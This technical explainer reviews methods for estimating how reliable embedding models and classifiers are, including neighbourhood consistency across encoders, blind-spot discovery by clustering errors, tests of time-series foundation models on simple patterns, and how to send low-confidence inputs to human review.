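A common way to check a classifier's answer is to train several classifiers from different random starting weights and see whether they agree. If half of them classify a photograph as a fox and half as a dog, the answer is doubtful.

This check does not work on raw embeddings, because an embedding has no correct value. Suppose one encoder represents a photograph of a fox as (1, 0) and another represents it as (0, 1). If all of the second encoder's embeddings are the first encoder's rotated by 90 degrees, both sets contain the same information, and rotating a linear classifier's weights in the same way preserves its predictions. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (Park, Julistiono and colleagues, 2023) proves that two encoders can place an input almost as far apart as the space allows and still lead to identical predictions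 on every task. Two encoders can also give an input the same embedding but relate it to different things. Both might represent the fox as (1, 0), while one places dogs around that point and the other places cats there.

Park and colleagues therefore compare neighbours. Rotating a space does not change which points are close together, so two equivalent encoders will give the fox the same neighbours. The method takes a fixed set of reference images from the training data and lists the k that are nearest to the test image in each encoder's space. For M encoders, the neighbourhood consistency is

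$$\mathrm{NC}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j} \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{|N_i \cup N_j|}$$

where N_i is encoder i's list of neighbours. The fraction is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

Suppose three encoders give a photograph these neighbours, with k = 4:

| Encoder | Nearest reference images |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, C, E |
| 3 | A, B, F, G |

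Encoders 1 and 2 share three of five images, which gives 0.6. Encoder 3 shares two of six with each of the others, which gives 0.33 for each pair. The total is 1.27, and dividing by 3² gives a consistency of 0.14. Three identical lists would score 0.33, not 1, because the formula adds three pairs but divides by nine. With ten encoders, the maximum is 0.45. The scale doesn't affect how images rank as long as the number of encoders stays the same.

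A shared neighbour helps because it works as an anchor. Suppose one reference image lies within a distance ε of the test image in every encoder's space, and the classifiers' outputs change by at most L for each unit of distance. Park and colleagues prove that the variance of the predictions for the test image is then at most

$$(\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon + \sigma)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions for the reference image. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the predictions for the test image have a standard deviation of at most 0.19.

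A second theorem covers images with no consistent neighbour. Such an image is either far from the reference set in every representation space or gets inconsistent predictions. This result requires stronger assumptions, including that the encoders lead to similar predictions for the reference images.

### How well agreement predicts errors

To test the score, Park and colleagues trained ten encoders with each of three methods, SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, changing only the random seed. They used 5,000 reference images and 100 neighbours. They then trained linear classifiers to tell apart every pair of classes (45 tasks for a dataset with ten classes) and averaged each test image's results. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

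They compared neighbourhood consistency with three simpler scores: the distance to the nearest reference image, the length of the embedding, and the variance of the raw embeddings across encoders. The table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between each score and the measured accuracy for some of the combinations. A negative number means the score's ranking tended to be the reverse of the accuracy ranking. TinyImageNet, STL-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs, like CIFAR-10.

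| Encoders and test images | Neighbourhood consistency | Distance | Length | Raw variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| BYOL (larger network), CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | −0.16 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| MoCo (larger network), CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| SimCLR trained on TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| BYOL (larger network) trained on TinyImageNet, STL-10 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

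With a correlation of 0.33, the score ranks the better-handled of two randomly chosen images higher about two times in three. This is useful for deciding which images to check first, but far too weak to certify that any single image is handled well.

Neighbourhood consistency had the highest correlation in 11 of 12 comparisons where the encoders had trained on the same dataset, but in only 11 of 18 where they had trained on TinyImageNet and were applied to another dataset. Deployment is usually more like the second case. Park and colleagues stress that their score never had a negative correlation, whereas the simpler scores sometimes did. This is a strong argument against distance and raw variance, but a weaker one against embedding length, which had a negative correlation only once in these 30 comparisons (−0.006) and needs no second encoder.

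Most teams have only one encoder and can't afford to train nine more. For these teams, Park and colleagues make ten copies of the encoder, add random noise to each copy's weights, and compare each image's neighbours across the copies. With too little noise, every image gets a perfect score, and with too much, the neighbours become random, so they choose the noise level at which scores vary most between images. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the single encoder's accuracy. The method requires access to the weights, so it would not work on an encoder offered only as an online service.

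It takes even less work to examine the values within a single embedding. In *Understanding Failure Modes of Self-Supervised Learning*, Kalibhat, Narang and colleagues (2022) found that correctly classified images tend to have a few features with values far from the rest, a pattern that misclassified images lack. Their Q-Score uses this pattern to predict, without labels, which images a classifier will get wrong.

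The Q-Score reached an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.90. This figure is hard to judge without the error rate, because a random score's area equals the share of images it is meant to detect. An area of 0.90 is impressive if that share is 20% but not if it is 85%. Kalibhat and colleagues also added the score to SimCLR's training, which improved accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories by a relative 3.26%. An increase of that size would raise an encoder's accuracy from 70% to about 72.3%.

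### Why encoders trained alike can agree and all be wrong

The anchor theorem limits how much predictions can differ from each other, but not how wrong they can be. Predictions from ten encoders can therefore match exactly for an image that all ten represent badly.

If ten SimCLR encoders learn from blurred training views to represent smeared and clear streets alike, a smeared photograph of a crossing could have the same neighbours in all ten embedding spaces. It would then get the highest possible consistency score, although none of the embeddings shows that the lens was dirty. The encoders can share this flaw because changing the random seed changes the starting weights but not the photographs, the alterations or the loss.

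Ten classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of images would all be wrong on one image in ten billion if their errors were independent, and on one image in ten if the errors all came from their shared training recipe.

Encoders trained in different ways give better but incomplete protection. Choi and colleagues found that four distinct encoders were worth at most about three independent ones on medical images. Mixing encoders also makes disagreement harder to interpret. CLIP might place a photograph of a fox near photographs with similar captions, while DINOv2 places it near animals in a similar pose, so their lists of neighbours could differ even if both represent the fox well. A team that mixes encoders would therefore need labelled examples to learn how much disagreement is normal.

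### Grouping errors to find blind spots

A score for each input doesn't show what the badly handled inputs have in common. If a classifier fails on zebras, a description of that problem is more useful than separate warnings about 200 images.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot as a set of images that people can describe with one concept and on which a classifier does much worse than on other images. Discovery methods search for such sets by grouping the embeddings of labelled test images. These methods don't need a list of possible problems in advance, but a person has to look at each group to work out what its images share.

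These methods are hard to judge on an ordinary classifier because nobody has a full list of its blind spots. Plumb and colleagues therefore deliberately created classifiers with known blind spots. They generated simple images with shapes of different colours, sizes and textures, and trained classifiers to detect a square. To create a blind spot, they mislabelled every training image with a certain combination of features, such as a square together with a circle, but kept the test labels correct. They made 100 classifiers with one to three blind spots each, and checked that accuracy was about 99% outside the blind spots and close to zero inside them.

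PlaneSpot takes the embeddings from the classifier's second-to-last layer and compresses each one to two numbers. It adds the classifier's confidence as a third, clusters the images, and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, so it ranks above a cluster of 500 images with 100 errors, which scores 20, and a cluster of three images, all misclassified, which scores 3.

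A proposed group counted towards a planted blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that blind spot. The blind spot counted as found if such groups together covered at least 80% of its images. Plumb and colleagues then repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, planting failures on categories such as zebras or elephants with people. They lowered both thresholds to 50% because this task was harder.

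| Method | Embeddings it groups | Blind spots found, artificial images | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own, in two dimensions | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP's | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | A separate classifier's | 43% | 9% |

Under the more lenient rule, even the best method missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs. A search that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has no blind spots. The groups the methods proposed were more reliable, at least on artificial images, where only 2% to 9% matched no planted blind spot. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate this rate for photographs, because a group that matches no planted blind spot might be a naturally occurring one.

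The methods found a smaller share of a classifier's blind spots when it had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. Most also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots, and all four did worse on those that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Plumb and colleagues suggest having people look at the two-dimensional map, because some known blind spots appear on it as small or oddly shaped clusters that an algorithm would probably miss.

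### Blind spots that the embeddings hide

Clustering a classifier's own embeddings can fail to reveal errors caused by information the embeddings lack. Suppose a test set for a dirty-lens detector contains 1,000 street photographs, five of them smeared, and the detector misses all five. If the encoder gives smeared and clear photographs the same embeddings, the five errors will be scattered among the clear photographs. Large clusters of street photographs will then have error rates of around 0.5%, and none will stand out.

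The planted blind spots could not expose this weakness. A classifier that gets nearly every image with a square and a circle wrong, and nearly every other image right, must have learned to tell the two groups of images apart, so its embeddings separate them. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that blind spots planted with wrong labels may differ from natural ones, and this is probably one of the differences.

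Grouping the errors by a second encoder's embeddings can help if that encoder captures the distinction the first one misses. On photographs, Domino did better than Spotlight partly because it used CLIP. But CLIP also represents some features poorly, such as which way an object faces, so errors that depend on direction could stay scattered in its embeddings too.

Discovery methods can also exaggerate a problem, because they search for errors. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a method could return only the other 10% and make it look as if the classifier always fails on such photographs. Researchers can check this by writing down what the group seems to share, collecting new images that fit the description, and measuring the error rate on those.

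### Testing forecasting models on simple patterns

A list of basic skills can reveal failures that neither embeddings nor clusters of errors would show. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a list for time-series foundation models. These models learn by predicting unseen values in large collections of measurements over time, and people then use them to forecast new series without further training.

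The test suite SimpleTimeBench generates time series from 28 processes. Four are simple trends or constants, such as straight lines and exponential growth. Nine are cycles, some with a changing speed or size. The other 15 are random, so a model that sees only the past can do no better than forecast a sensible average or repeat the last value. Each model receives 208 time steps and forecasts the next 48.

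Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto. Chronos-2 did best overall and forecast many of the patterns well, but all three models shared some faults. The table shows averages over the trends and cycles.

| Measure | Ideal | Chronos-2 | Toto | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that err towards the historical average | 50% | 69% | 66% | 80% |
| Actual movement from step to step, divided by forecast movement | 1 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.20 |

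If a series has averaged 10 and rises to 20, a forecast of 17 errs towards the average and one of 22 errs away from it. The second row means that the real series moved about twice as much between steps as the forecasts did. Exponential growth was a particular problem. According to *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026), the developers of the original Chronos had already reported that it handled linear trends accurately but struggled with exponential ones.

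The training data may be partly responsible. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) finds that much of the data used to train two such models probably follows daily or weekly cycles, and that the published examples of artificial training series also lean heavily towards cycles. A model trained mostly on values that return to their average may therefore predict the same for new data.

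The most striking failure involved leading indicators. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave each model a second series that was an exact copy of the target, running 48 steps ahead. Copying the last 48 values of this series would have given a perfect forecast, with an error of 0. On random walks, however, Chronos-2's error relative to repeating the target's last value fell only from 1.02 without the indicator to 0.98 with it.

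When the second series included the target's future values at the matching time steps, Chronos-2 forecast the target almost perfectly. It can therefore copy from another series, and its difficulty seems to lie in recognising that one series runs ahead of the other. The test measures forecasts, not internal features, so it doesn't show whether Chronos-2 fails to represent the delay or represents it but doesn't use it.

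### When fine-tuning repairs one skill and damages another

Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a single kind of pattern helped. After training on exponential series, it improved by more than 50% on three measures for those series, so its input rescaling does not make exponential growth impossible to learn. Training on leading indicators reduced errors by 17% to 24%, but the model was still far from copying the answer.

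Training on all the patterns at once worked much less well. The average percentage error fell by only 4% to 7%, and the model still made little use of the leading indicators. It got better at some patterns and worse at others. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot retain all these skills at once. The evidence is weak because they fine-tuned only one model, and they accept that longer training or a different training method might help. There is stronger evidence that a team should rerun the whole list of tests after repairing one skill.

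To see whether the failures matter outside artificial data, researchers forecast the flow of the Delaware River from hourly measurements at two points 100 miles apart. Changes upstream take about 14 hours to reach the downstream gauge, so the upstream gauge is a leading indicator. The researchers compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a model with 840 parameters that trained for a few minutes on an ordinary processor. In a second test, they supplied future NVIDIA share prices as the indicator. These prices would not be available in practice, but supplying them shows what a model does with a perfect indicator.

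| Scaled forecast error | Without indicator | With indicator |
|---|---|---|
| River, DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| River, Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| NVIDIA, DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 |
| NVIDIA, Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

DLinear gained far more from the indicator than Chronos-2 did in both tests. On the river, the two models still ended up almost equal because Chronos-2 had started with a much better forecast, so that result alone is no reason to replace Chronos-2. For forecasts that depend mainly on a leading indicator, a small model trained for the purpose is worth trying first.

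### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what the test found.

| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Encoders disagree about one input's neighbours | Abstain, or send the original input to a person |
| An input is far from all reference images in every encoder's space | Send it to a person, and collect labelled examples like it |
| Errors share a feature, and new images confirm it | Collect data for that group, and send its members to a person in the meantime |
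| Inputs that need different answers get the same embedding | Add a second encoder with different training |
| A model lacks a skill that the job requires | Use another model, or fine-tune it and repeat every test |

A system can send a whole group of inputs to a person only if it can identify the group's members as they arrive. For smeared images of streets, this may require a separate check, such as a direct measure of sharpness.

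Abstaining lowers the error rate at the cost of coverage, the share of inputs that the system handles by itself. Suppose a system classifies 10,000 images and gets 500 wrong, and a reliability score sorts the images like this:

| Images, by reliability score | Number | Errors | Reviews needed to catch one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Next tenth | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
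| The rest | 8,000 | 200 | 40 |

If the system handles every image itself, the error rate is 5%. Sending the lowest-scoring tenth to a person leaves 300 errors among 9,000 images, or 3.3%. Sending the lowest-scoring fifth leaves 200 among 8,000, or 2.5%. If the score were useless, the error rate would stay at 5% however many images were sent to a person.

The last column helps in deciding how many images to review. If preventing one error is worth 20 reviews, and reviewers are always right, it makes sense to review the lowest fifth but not the rest. If preventing one error is worth 100 reviews, as it might be with a missed tumour, a person should review every image.

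These numbers are invented, and a team can't work out its own error rates from a published correlation. It needs to run the score on labelled examples from the place where it will use the system and count the errors at each score level. It should also keep checking some of the images the system handles alone, because a score based on agreement will miss errors that all the encoders share. In the example, a random sample of 400 of the 8,000 accepted images would contain about ten errors. If several have something in common, they may reveal a blind spot that the earlier tests missed.
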